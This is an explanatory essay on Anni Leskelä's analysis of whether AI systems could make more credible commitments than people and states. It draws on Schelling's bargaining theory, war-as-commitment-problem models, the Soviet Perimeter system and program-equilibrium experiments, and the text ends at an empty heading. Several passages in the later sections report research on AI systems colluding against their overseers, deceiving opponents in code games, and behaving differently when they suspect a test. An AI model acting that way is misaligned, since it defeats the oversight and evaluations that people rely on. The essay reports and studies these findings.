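# Anni Leskelä on whether AI systems could make more credible commitments than people and states

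## Schelling's theory of commitment and the question Leskelä asks

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a way of binding oneself in advance to an action one might later prefer not to take. The action may be conditional, as when a state pledges to retaliate if a neighbour attacks. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect it to be kept. Economists and students of war have worked on the subject since the 1950s because the outcome of a negotiation often depends less on strength or skill than on who can make a final position believable. In 2020 Anni Leskelä asked whether advanced AI systems could make credible commitments to one another, and perhaps do so better than people and states.

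### Leskelä's post

Leskelä wrote for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a London-based group that researches how to reduce the risk of suffering on an astronomical scale. Her post appeared in two nearly identical versions, as *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* on the forum LessWrong and as *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* on the Center's own site. The LessWrong version was online by 8 December 2020, when the Center's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020* listed it among the year's public research. A major theme of the Center's work that year was bargaining failure, an outcome such as war or no deal that is worse for every party than some agreement they could have reached.

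Leskelä considers what she calls a multipolar scenario, a future with several powerful AI systems, none of which has a decisive advantage over the rest, and no outside law that anyone can enforce on all of them. She compares this to present international relations. On standard theories, she writes, nations cannot avoid conflict indefinitely, mainly because they cannot reliably commit to peace even when they would all prefer it. AI systems with a much greater ability to commit could avoid this problem. She does not claim that they will have this ability, which she says is not self-evident even for systems far more capable than humans.

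Leskelä's stated purpose is mostly to establish whether and how such systems could make credible commitments at all, which is narrower than the title might suggest. She explores the consequences only tentatively and leaves a fuller treatment to later work. She also largely sets aside whether AI systems could commit credibly to humans, which she calls an interesting question in its own right.

Leskelä devotes one sentence to the older theory, citing the American economist Thomas Schelling for the point that credible commitments can stabilise agreements that benefit everyone and can also make threats more efficient. She does not explain his argument, so a reader who wants to know why the same ability does both has to go back to Schelling.

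### The power to bind oneself

Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he got the idea in graduate school from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory, not the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he continually saw the idea at work. He set it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

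The essay concentrates on the part of bargaining in which more for one side means less for the other, and leaves aside the search for mutually profitable arrangements. There is usually a range of outcomes that both sides prefer to no deal. If both know the range, each knows that the other would retreat from any point inside it rather than lose the deal, so no point is a natural place to stop. Schelling argues that one party can create a stopping place by giving up its own freedom to retreat. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

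His main example is the sale of a house. The buyer values it at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Schelling does not give the lowest price the seller would take, so suppose it is $15,000 and each side knows the other's limit. Any price between $15,000 and $20,000 then leaves both better off than no sale. The buyer can announce that $16,000 is his final offer, but the seller has no reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain $1,000 by paying $19,000.

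Now the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party. If he pays more than $16,000 for the house, he forfeits $5,000. The gains to each side at various prices become:

| Outcome | Buyer's gain without the bet | Buyer's gain with the bet | Seller's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $1,000 |
| Sale at $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $2,000 |
| Sale at $19,000 | $1,000 | −$4,000 | $4,000 |
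| No sale | $0 | $0 | $0 |

With the bet in force, the buyer does better by walking away than by paying more than $16,000. The seller can work out that holding out for $17,000 now leads to no sale and no gain, while selling at $16,000 gains $1,000. So the seller gives in, and the buyer gets $4,000 of the $5,000 to be divided, without ever paying the forfeit.

Schelling observes that it is easier to prove something true than something false. The bet turns the buyer's false statement ("I would not pay more than $16,000") into a true one, so he has not deceived anybody. He could also have made it true by moving his business away from the neighbourhood, so that the house was worth only $16,000 to him, but then he would have gained nothing from the lower price. The bet changes his incentives only if the price is above $16,000, which he means to avoid.

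On these figures, the forfeit must be at least $4,000, because that is what the buyer would gain by buying at a price just above his limit. With a forfeit of $3,000, the seller could still press him to pay up to $17,000.

The manoeuvre works only if the commitment is hard to undo and the seller can see and understand it before settling on his own position. A secret bet only reduces the buyer's flexibility. The seller must also be unable to negotiate with the third party. The third party collects the $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the buyer will not do, so the claim is worth nothing to its holder. The seller can therefore offer the third party a modest sum, say $100, to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. A third party who cares only about money accepts, and the haggling resumes. In Schelling's terms, the forfeit is a transfer cost and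 not a real cost. The money would only change hands, so everyone concerned can gain by agreeing to cancel the bet. Bets with many people would be harder to buy out, as would a bet with an institution whose business depended on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Even a well-made commitment can prevent a deal. An enraged seller may keep the house out of spite. If the seller's true minimum is $17,000, the bet prevents a sale that would have suited both sides, and if the seller has already bound himself to $19,000 in the same way, the two are deadlocked. A device like the bet is also not always available. Schelling thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of making commitments.

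### Threats and promises

The buyer in the house example commits to an action, whereas someone who makes a threat commits to a response to what somebody else does. Schelling uses the word "threat" only when the speaker would prefer not to carry out the response when the time came. Someone who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is only giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. Saying that he will blow them both up unless the other person closes the window is a threat in Schelling's sense, and nobody will believe it unless the speaker has somehow left himself no choice.

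One of the small games in *The Strategy of Conflict* shows how commitment can make a threat work. If the target complies, the threatener gains 1 and the target gets 0. If the target defies the threat and the threatener relents, the threatener gets 0 and the target gains 1. If the target defies the threat and the threatener punishes, the threatener loses *Y* and the target loses *X*. Without a commitment, the threatener relents when defied, because getting 0 is better than losing *Y*. The target foresees this and defies. If the target can see that the threatener is committed to punishing defiance, it complies, because getting 0 is better than losing *X*. The threatener then gains 1 without having to punish.

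A deterrent threat succeeds only if the threatener doesn't have to carry it out. Its purpose is to prevent an act, and punishment comes only after the act, when the threat has already failed and both sides would be better off forgetting about it. The more certain the punishment looks beforehand, the less likely it is to happen. But if the target sees a way for the threatener to back out, the threat loses force, because the target knows the threatener will want to take it.

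It also follows that the threatener need not have less to lose than the target. Schelling disagreed with the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had characterised threats by the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". The driver of a new car can threaten to smash into an old one, and if the other driver believes the threat, it does not matter which car would suffer more damage.

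The chance that the threat fails does matter. The threatener may have misjudged the target, or the message may not arrive. If the threat fails with probability *P*, the threatener gains 1 with probability 1 − *P* and loses *Y* with probability *P*. The threat is worth making only if (1 − *P*) − *PY* is greater than zero, that is, if *P* is below 1/(1 + *Y*). If *Y* is 9, the threat is no longer worth making once the failure rate reaches ten per cent. Schelling's remedy is to commit to a chance of punishment instead of a certainty. If *X* and *Y* are both 9, a one-in-five chance still deters a target who understands it, and the threatener can then tolerate a failure rate of about 36 per cent.

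A promisor has to deliver when a promise succeeds, whereas someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only when it fails. A larger promise than necessary therefore wastes resources every time it works, while an oversized threat requires nothing extra as long as the other side believes it and complies.

Schelling introduces the promise through company law. Textbooks list among the privileges of a corporation the right to sue and the "right" to be sued. The second is a privilege because a company that nobody could sue would find it hard to borrow, since a lender would have no way to enforce repayment. Being open to a lawsuit lets the company make a promise that others will rely on, though it may regret this after a default.

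A threat is useless if its target can release the threatener from it, whereas the recipient of a promise can usually either hold the promisor to it or let him off. Parties need promises whenever an agreement leaves somebody with a reason to cheat. Schelling illustrates this with what is now called a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players prefer cooperation to what each can secure alone, but either can gain by cheating a partner who cooperates. If the players move in turn, only the second needs to be able to promise, but if they move at the same time, both do.

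Being unable to make a binding commitment can hurt a person. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, and both look for a way to make the promise binding. One desperate solution is for the prisoner to confess to something the kidnapper could use to blackmail him.

A single commitment often combines a threat with a promise. The threat of a relentless hunt will not bring spies forward unless the government also promises immunity to those who give themselves up, because otherwise they have nothing to gain by complying. The two effects in Leskelä's sentence about Schelling, more stable agreements and more efficient threats, therefore both come from the ability to commit, which lets parties make promises as well as threats. In the version of her post on the Center's site, Leskelä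 writes that commitments could cause significant losses for almost any set of goals by making threats more feasible.

### What Leskelä means by commitment ability

Leskelä adapts Schelling's concept, defining an agent's commitment ability as the extent to which it can make other agents' model of what it will do match its own model of itself or its actual intentions. The model may be conditional ("it will retaliate if attacked") or probabilistic ("it will retaliate one time in five"). She acknowledges that this departs from the usual understanding of commitment, but prefers it because it captures a broader transparency that matters in bargaining.

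Leskelä's definition departs from Schelling's more than it may seem. Suppose the seller in the house example can read the buyer's mind. The buyer has made no bet. He intends to stop at $16,000, but he knows that if the seller refuses, he will change his mind and pay $19,000. The seller's model of the buyer matches the buyer's model of himself in every detail, so by Leskelä's definition the buyer's commitment ability is excellent. By Schelling's standard he has committed himself to nothing, and the seller can hold out for $19,000. Being readable has weakened the buyer, because he can no longer bluff.

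An agent can also give up options without the other side knowing. In the game of chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws out his steering wheel, he can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. But if he throws it out in the dark, he may well die, because the other driver doesn't know that he can't swerve. Schelling requires both that an agent lose options and that the other side know it. Leskelä's definition requires the other side to know everything relevant that the agent might do, but doesn't require the agent to give anything up.

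This may often be enough for promises, because an agent that really does prefer to keep an agreement needs only to show that it does. But a threatener by definition would rather not carry out the punishment, and if others can read its preferences perfectly, they will see that reluctance. To threaten credibly, it must also change its incentives or remove its own choice. Leskelä does not draw this conclusion herself, but it follows from her definition and Schelling's taken together. It means that greater transparency among AI systems would not automatically make them better at threatening one another.

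Leskelä distinguishes the older idea of a commitment mechanism from what she calls an approach to commitment. A commitment mechanism is a way of binding oneself more strongly to certain future actions so that outsiders can believe it. Her example is a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel. An approach to commitment is a broader framework that agents can use to assess and increase their own or others' ability to commit. She treats agents' misjudgments of their own future conduct as noise, which should ideally be too small to affect bargaining much.

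Leskelä points out another weakness in her definition. An agent could be fully open about its intentions but still hide relevant facts about the world, or about processes it started earlier that are now separate from it. For example, it might prove that it sincerely intends never to attack a rival after it has already released a device that will. This satisfies her definition but goes against the spirit of commitment. Yet she thinks it would be impossibly strict to demand that agents hide no relevant context, because even a minute difference between two agents' beliefs could matter in ways that nobody could predict or that would take too much effort to trace.

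## How people and states bind themselves, and where they fail

In a footnote to his 1956 essay, Schelling remarked that there is no simple, universal way to make commitments. People and nations can try many methods, he added, but most are ambiguous, unsure or only occasionally available. He contrasted this with an imaginary society in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If the two sides there know each other's limits, whoever makes the first firm offer wins. In most of the real world, the outcome depends on who can commit, by what means, and whether the other side will understand. Leskelä asks whether AI systems could improve on this uneven record.

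### People

An enforceable contract can make a promise credible. A company can borrow, for example, because its lenders can sue it. But courts cannot make every promise credible. Schelling mentions price agreements that the law refuses to enforce, and a contractor who has no assets to pay damages. Courts also cannot easily enforce something that nobody can observe. A man who sells his vote in a secret ballot cannot prove how he voted, so the buyer may have to make payment depend on whether the preferred candidate wins. The law also deliberately refuses to enforce some commitments. Leskelä notes that a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract binding him to kill his hostages unless he gets what he wants.

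People can stake their reputation when no court will enforce a promise. Schelling imagines two parties who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. If one pays first, the other may keep his money. If they divide the sum into many small payments and take turns, neither risks more than one instalment, and each has a reason to keep the other's trust. Reputation can also support a tough demand. A union that negotiates with many employers can tell one of them that a concession would weaken it everywhere else, but an employer with a single plant cannot make this argument. The union's argument works only if outsiders can see both the initial demand and the result, so the employer may insist on secret talks.

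Leskelä points out that when the stakes rise over time, a reputation for honesty is poor evidence of what someone will do later. Someone who plans to cheat once the prize is large enough also has reason to behave honestly while it is small.

People can also bind themselves by sending someone else to bargain. If the buyer in the house example is an agent whose board has authorised him to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months, the seller gains nothing by pressing him for more. An agent may also have different incentives from the person he represents. After a car accident, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private driver can, because it expects many more accidents and needs a reputation for carrying out such threats.

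Leskelä gives a similar example, citing the economists Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd (1987). A company wants to keep a rival out of its market, but the rival expects the company to give way if a price war would hurt the company's profits. The owners can appoint a manager whose only task is to keep the company in the market, whatever the profit margin. The rival must then expect a fight. The arrangement fails if the rival thinks the owners will change the manager's instructions as soon as it enters. Leskelä cites Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer for the general point that the commitment to a delegate's new incentives must itself be credible.

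Oaths depend on the beliefs of the people who swear them. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, recounts that Greek city-states exchanged oaths in the fifth century BCE because breaking one carried social, diplomatic and perhaps divine costs. During the Peloponnesian Wars, oaths were sometimes not enough, so the two sides also exchanged hostages. The other side must also know that the swearer takes the oath seriously. In a variation on his imaginary society, Schelling supposes that only the members of a cult regard "cross my heart" as binding. If everyone knows who belongs to the cult, only its members can commit themselves.

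People may also have an advantage apart from commitment devices. Leskelä credits the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the point that all humans share an evolutionary history and are strongly adapted for social coordination. She thinks humans could therefore be much better at credibility and honesty than AI systems trained separately and by different methods. This suggestion comes from a conversation, and she doesn't estimate how large the advantage might be.

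### Why states cannot simply promise peace

States have reputations, envoys and oaths too, but no court can hold them to their agreements. The political scientist Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), explains why this can lead to war even when both sides would prefer a deal. (Leskelä cites a 2004 paper of his.) War destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, so some peaceful settlement must leave both better off, even if they cannot divide the prize. If one state has a 60 per cent chance of winning a territory by force, both would do better to draw lots at the same odds and avoid the destruction. But the loser of the draw could still go to war, because no court would enforce the result as it would if two businesses had agreed to binding arbitration.

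The problem is worst when power is shifting quickly. Suppose two states must divide something worth 100 now and another 100 later. (These numbers are illustrative, not Powell's.) If they fight now, the declining state has a 0.8 probability of winning everything in both periods, and each side loses 20 from the fighting, whoever wins. The declining state can therefore expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 from war, and the rising state 0.2 × 200 − 20 = 20.

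By the second period, the odds will have reversed. A war over the remaining 100 would then cost each side 10, so the declining state could expect only 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10 from it, and the rising state 0.8 × 100 − 10 = 70. To prevent a war now, the rising state must promise more than 40 later, even if it gives up all of the first 100.

| Outcome | Declining state | Rising state |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 140 | 20 |
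| Peace, and the rising state dictates terms later | 100 + 10 = 110 | 90 |
| Peace, and the rising state later gives the most it can credibly offer | 100 + 30 = 130 | 70 |
| Peace, with a binding promise of 50 later | 100 + 50 = 150 | 50 |

If the rising state could bind itself to hand over 50 in the second period, both states would be better off than if they fought. But by then the rising state can get 70 by fighting, so it will never hand over more than 30, and it will hand over only 10 if it can dictate terms. The declining state foresees this and attacks while it is still strong.

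Powell's general result is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than the amount peace would save. In the example, the amount the rising state can get by fighting increases by 50, from 20 to 70, while avoiding war now saves only 40. A slower shift would be less dangerous. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, the rising state could get just 50 by fighting later, so it could credibly offer the other 50 and the peace would hold.

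Neither state in this example is misinformed. The declining state fights because it correctly predicts how its rival will behave. The rising state is easy to predict but cannot bind itself, like the house buyer whose mind the seller can read.

Powell finds the same mechanism in two other situations. When striking first brings an advantage, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. And when states bargain over a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, a side that concedes today is weaker in every later negotiation. He separately warns that deterring an enemy forever may cost more than a war to remove the threat. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter to his secretary of state that the cost of permanent readiness might drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

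The inability to commit to peace, which Leskelä emphasises, is one of two standard explanations for war. The other is that states misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and Powell says most formal research on war in the preceding decade focused on this explanation. He accepts that misjudgment matters, but thinks it explains long wars poorly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. It also doesn't explain well why Britain went to war in 1939, after becoming more certain about Hitler's aims.

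### Whether states tie their hands

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) describes two ways for states to make their intentions believable, which he calls tying hands and sinking costs. Leaders tie their hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. They sink costs by spending money that they cannot recover whatever happens, which suggests that they care about the dispute. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war.

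Leskelä cites Fearon for the example of an army that reduces its own options by mobilising troops who would be too costly to recall. Fearon, however, classes mobilisation as a sunk cost. Branislav Slantchev argues in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (2005) that it is both. A government pays for the troops whether or not it fights, but having them ready also improves its chance of winning, which makes it more willing to fight if challenged. In his model, unlike Fearon's, leaders may sometimes bluff.

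Schelling thought the United States had bound itself in much of the world. His main example in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, is West Berlin. The 7,000 American soldiers there could not have stopped the Soviet army, but if they had been killed, the United States could not have stayed out of the war. The United States also used a treaty and a 1955 resolution of Congress to stake its reputation on defending Taiwan. Schelling believed such commitments supported one another, because a retreat in one place would make American threats elsewhere less believable.

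Some of his examples remove choices from a government altogether. Chiang Kai-shek, the leader of Taiwan, moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, an island that would have been hard to evacuate under attack. This left him little choice but to defend it, and put pressure on the United States to help him. A Norwegian directive of 1949 required officers to mobilise after an armed attack even without government orders, and to assume that any order to stop was false.

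Schelling also uses Berlin as an example of a loophole. The Western powers had committed themselves firmly to West Berlin but only vaguely to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up, they could interpret their obligations as not requiring force, and Schelling thinks the Soviets probably expected this.

In his 2025 book, *Untied Hands*, Reiter argues that such loopholes are the rule. He claims that leaders want to be able to stay out of the wrong war, so they seldom tie their hands, and when they do, they tie them as loosely as they can. They prefer to sink costs, which makes a threat more credible but leaves them free to choose whether to fight. Fearon recommends the opposite preference.

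Reiter's evidence comes mainly from the Cold War. He finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 contains language flexible enough for a signatory to stay out of a war without clearly breaking it. He acknowledges an exception in Lyndon Johnson, who believed in 1964 that an alliance obliged the United States to defend South Vietnam. Truman, Eisenhower and Kennedy sent troops to Europe for reasons other than tying their hands. Crises since 1945 have almost never turned into war by accident. Among attempts at coercion involving nuclear-armed states, he finds only one partial case of success through fear of such an accident, the Cuban Missile Crisis. Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all pretended to be mad, without success.

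Schelling and Reiter disagree more about what governments did than about how commitment works. Reiter thinks that at least some of these methods would bind a state, and that leaders avoid them for that reason. He has better evidence about the presidents' motives, because he could use archives that were closed when Schelling wrote. But Schelling reports that when the administration asked Congress to let it station divisions in Europe, it argued openly that their presence would automatically involve the United States in any attack. Saying this in public can make it harder for a government to back down, whatever the president privately intended.

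If Reiter is right, states lack binding commitments to fight partly because they do not want them, and a better commitment device would not change that. His argument does not extend to promises of peace. The rising state in the example above would want to bind itself to hand over 50, because it would then keep 50 instead of the 20 it can expect from war.

### Perimeter and the false alarms

The best-known apparent exception to Reiter's claim is Perimeter, a Soviet nuclear command system that many writers call the Dead Hand. Leskelä uses it as an example of automatic retaliation that sensors alone could trigger, though she says only that the Soviet Union "presumably" built such systems. After interviewing Russians who had designed and operated Perimeter, Bruce Blair (1993) called it a doomsday machine. According to more recent accounts, a person makes the final decision.

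Pavel Podvig (2025) explains the procedure in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. In peacetime, Soviet nuclear forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders suspected an attack, they could send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. It also authorised a reserve command post to order retaliation, but only if the post confirmed that nuclear weapons had exploded and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. Perimeter could then send up special missiles to transmit the launch order directly to the silos.

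In the 1980s Soviet officials discussed letting the reserve post launch automatically in a period of threat, and warning the adversary when they switched this mode on. Podvig reports that the leadership did not give the idea enough support and that the system never operated this way. *Gorbachev and the End of the Arms Race*, on the journalist David Hoffman's website, also describes second thoughts about full automation and says that three duty officers would have made the decision. A book extract in Engadget's *Hitting the Books* says that one low-ranking officer in a bunker would have made it. Reiter, in *Leaders without Reason and Machines without Souls*, concludes that no state has given a computer the power to start a war. Perimeter made retaliation more likely if the leaders died, but on these accounts a person could still have refused to launch.

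Leskelä adds that the Soviet Union hardly mentioned Perimeter to outsiders, which she calls inexplicable. A threat can't deter an enemy who has never heard of it. Valery Yarynich, who worked on the system, described another purpose for it in a passage quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. If radar picked up an ambiguous signal, the leaders could switch Perimeter on and wait, instead of launching at once for fear of losing the chance. This could reassure leaders in Moscow whether or not Washington knew about the system. That purpose makes the secrecy less puzzling, but it makes Perimeter a poorer example of a commitment to an adversary.

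The leaders had good reason to wait, because warning systems on both sides made mistakes. Borning (1987) notes that the American system wrongly reported approaching Soviet missiles several times. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported several American launches after its software misread a signal in difficult lighting. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, could not confirm the launches visually and doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles, so he reported a false alarm. In January 1978, a commander showing a radar station to a visiting official ran training data that showed a Chinese attack, and the alarm reached the General Staff.

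Leskelä writes that such errors, some caused by unusual weather, led to mistaken near-launches. Podvig thinks the danger in 1983 has been exaggerated. He finds no evidence that the General Staff considered acting on the alarm, and at most it would have sent the preliminary command. Operators knew that their equipment was unreliable and treated its warnings accordingly. When a technical fault in the mid-1970s sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on combat alert, operators at all but one recognised the mistake and did not follow the order.

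This correction does not undermine Leskelä's wider point that even a simple commitment mechanism needs well-chosen trigger conditions, and that choosing them requires a good understanding of the environment and the other side. The satellite error in 1983 would not have caused even a fully automatic Perimeter to fire, since it also required evidence of nuclear explosions. A system that responded to satellite warnings alone might have fired. Waiting for explosions does not remove the risk entirely. RAND, an American research institute, still includes a mistaken indication of attack from Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, among three ways an inadvertent nuclear war could begin.

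## Whether AI systems could bind themselves better

Leskelä sets three tests for any approach that AI systems might use to make commitments. First, it should work for many kinds of promise and contract. People often rely instead on whatever their situation offers. For example, she writes that lending an expensive camera to a sibling is safer than lending it to a stranger because siblings expect to keep dealing with each other. Second, the approach should not depend on one particular AI design, or should at least suit the designs that developers are likely to build. Third, its benefits to the agents who use it should outweigh its drawbacks. She thinks none of her candidates obviously passes these tests.

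### Programs that read each other

Early writers on AI safety often assumed that advanced systems would have elegant designs and could check one another's source code. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) showed how such checks could allow cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Instead of choosing an action, each player submits a program that can read the other player's program. If both submit the same program, which cooperates when the other program's text is identical to its own and otherwise defects, both cooperate.

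To see why neither player would switch, suppose that mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The second player has submitted the matching program, and the first considers three options:

| First player's program | First player's action | Second player's action | First player's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
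| The matching program | Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 |
| Always cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | Defect | Defect | 1 |

Neither player can get the payoff of 5, because a player can defect only by submitting a program with different text, and the other program then defects too. A pair of programs is called a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by changing only their own program.

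This approach does well on the first of Leskelä's tests. Tennenholtz proved that programs of this kind can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to minimise its payoff. Some of these outcomes are lopsided. With the payoffs above, one program could always cooperate while the other cooperated only 40 per cent of the time, giving the players expected payoffs of 1.2 and 4.2. The first player would accept this because it would get at most 1 by deviating. Cooperation is not guaranteed, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

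The matching program is fragile, however, because a rewrite that behaves in exactly the same way fails the comparison (Glass 2026, *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*). Later theorists replaced the comparison with a search for a proof. One of their programs, DupocBot, cooperates only if it finds a proof, within a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted proofs are long enough, even though it looks as if each would wait for the other. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022) contains this result and warns that even single games between such programs have counterintuitive and poorly understood outcomes. Reading code has been harder to use in practice. Glass reports that in a 2013 tournament that let programs read each other's code, the top three ignored the code and played at random.

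Programs may be able to cooperate without full access to each other's code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) gave each program only a belief about which program it faced. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency made more cooperation sustainable, and simulated evolution also selected for more cooperation. They see this as a possible danger because AI systems meant to check one another might instead cooperate against their overseers.

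Language models can now play these games without human programmers. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But an error rate of one in eight would be a serious problem if the stakes were high, and the models only had to answer a narrow question about short programs.

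The researchers also had models write programs against each other over ten rounds of revision. Models told to deceive tried to exploit their opponents and sometimes wrote code meant mainly to mislead, but they did not substantially outscore those opponents. In simulated evolution on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, both a cooperative population and a deceptive one were stable. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the models learned to respond to what they had already seen.

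Glass had players write their strategies in plain language instead of code. A language model read both texts and decided whether the first player would share a sum of money with the second or keep it all. Strategies that shared only with cooperative partners did better than those that always shared or always kept the money. A language model can recognise the same policy in different words, which the matching program cannot, but it sometimes misjudges a cooperative partner. Those mistakes were costly in this game because a player lost about five times as much by being refused a share as by giving one.

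In all these experiments, the submitted text determined the player's action. A model that submits a program in effect hands its decision to something simpler that others can read. The model itself does not need to be readable, as long as it cannot override the program or get around it by acting elsewhere. The experiments guarantee that it cannot, but rival AI systems would have to arrange this themselves.

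### Reading and testing trained networks

Leskelä doubts that AI systems themselves will be readable in the way that program equilibrium requires. Progress in 2020 came mainly from training in ever larger and more complex environments, and less from understanding the building blocks of thought. She reasoned that if this continued, advanced systems could be as messy and opaque as human brains, and would probably differ from one another more than human brains do. Program equilibrium would then fail her second test, because it would depend on a kind of AI that developers were not building.

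Leskelä conjectures that superhuman systems could discover simpler principles of intelligence and redesign themselves around them, especially if being easier for others to interpret won them more trade. AI systems would then become good at commitment only after this redesign, even if earlier ones were highly capable in other ways. She notes that even an elegant design might not be easy to interpret.

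Designers might instead build systems from parts that others could inspect one at a time. But Leskelä thinks an agent could use a trustworthy-looking part for an underhanded purpose. She adds that being able to explain a system's decisions does not directly let others verify what it will do in a particular negotiation.

A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, was more optimistic. The commenter thought one advanced neural network might well be able to examine another and verify its commitment, because scrutinising a network may be easier than hiding intentions in it. An agent could still replace its network after the inspection, so the commenter suggested that the agent also commit to using the inspected network, for example through a blockchain, a shared record that no single party can easily alter.

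Current research gives this hope limited support. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes between reading words and producing them, into ordinary text. The company developed it because activations are hard to understand, even with recent tools. If models can translate other models' activations, advanced systems may not need human researchers to interpret them. But describing what a network is computing now does not yet reliably predict what it will do in situations it has not yet faced. In a talk on FAR.AI's website, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the leader of one research team describes moving to more pragmatic work, which the team can check on measurable tasks with today's models.

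Another reply is that two agents of roughly human intelligence could test each other without reading each other's networks. They could exchange code, and each could run a copy of the other in invented situations, such as one where the copy has an opportunity to betray its partner, and watch what it does. This would work for any AI that can be copied, and it could cover as many situations as the tester can invent.

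The weakness is that the copy may realise it is being tested. Language models often suspect this, so Anthropic made the scenarios in Petri, its automated tool for testing models' behaviour, more realistic, as its *Alignment Science Blog* announced in January 2026. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes what a language model appears to believe, and that models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to play a role. A copy that behaves well in an invented crisis may therefore be hiding its intentions or acting out the story.

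Tests can still reveal something. The same Anthropic blog reports that its audits can catch a model trained to commit overt sabotage. An agent that cannot tell tests from real opportunities also has a reason to behave well in both. A rival cares most about what the agent would do with a single chance to seize a decisive advantage, but tests reveal least about this because such a chance is hard to fake convincingly. An agent that hands over a copy of itself also loses the ability to bluff, like the house buyer whose mind the seller can read, because the other side can test what terms it would really accept.

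### A more capable arbitrator

If agents cannot read each other's intentions, they could jointly build a far more capable system to do it for them. Leskelä imagines an arbitrator that only verifies whether agents intend to keep their commitments. Because it would not punish those who break them, agents that disagree about what a society's rules should be might still accept it. If several agents of similar ability built it together, each could be fairly confident that no other had secretly biased it.

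This approach could cover many kinds of agreement and would not depend on one design of AI. Its main problem is the resources it would need. The arbitrator would have to stay well ahead of every agent it assessed, so it would need to grow as they did, and the agents would have to supply these resources out of their gains from better agreements. Leskelä is not sure the gains would be large enough. She suggests that the agents might need the arbitrator only during an unstable early period. After that, there might be few valuable agreements left to make, possibly because the agents had already settled into fairly cooperative relations.

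Nobody knows how much more capable the arbitrator would have to be. As a warning, Leskelä points to the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have mapped its connections but still mostly do not understand how the network works, even though human brains have far more neurons. She puts the human figure at 8.6 billion, but the usual estimate is about ten times that. She expects that an arbitrator would have to rely partly on an agent's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

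A commenter questioned the comparison with the worm, because scientists seem to have its wiring diagram but not the strengths of the connections, and so cannot run the network. An AI system could give an arbitrator both the diagram and the strengths. Language models are a closer comparison. Their developers have every connection strength and can run the model as often as they like, but still find its internal activations hard to understand. The difficulty of understanding a network is therefore real, though the worm may be a poor example of it.

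The same discussion raised the question of whether such an arbitrator would be a singleton, a single power above all others. Leskelä says the world would no longer be truly multipolar if a system could punish defectors, which is one reason she considers an arbitrator that only verifies. But a system more capable than everyone else that collects resources from them might still be able to do more than its builders intended.

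Recent experiments show that language models can cooperate much more when they have the help of a trusted third party. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested six models in four games where each player is tempted to exploit the others' cooperation. On a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 100 means everyone cooperates, the models averaged 7 without help. They averaged 70 when they could hand their decision to a mediator whose rules they had proposed and voted on, and 80 when they could agree on contracts with payments that depended on what each player did.

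But the mediator always followed its published rules, and the contracts took effect automatically. The models did not have to build or fund a trustworthy institution, and the mediator did not have to judge anyone's intentions, which is the hard part of the arbitrator's job.

### Chains of trust

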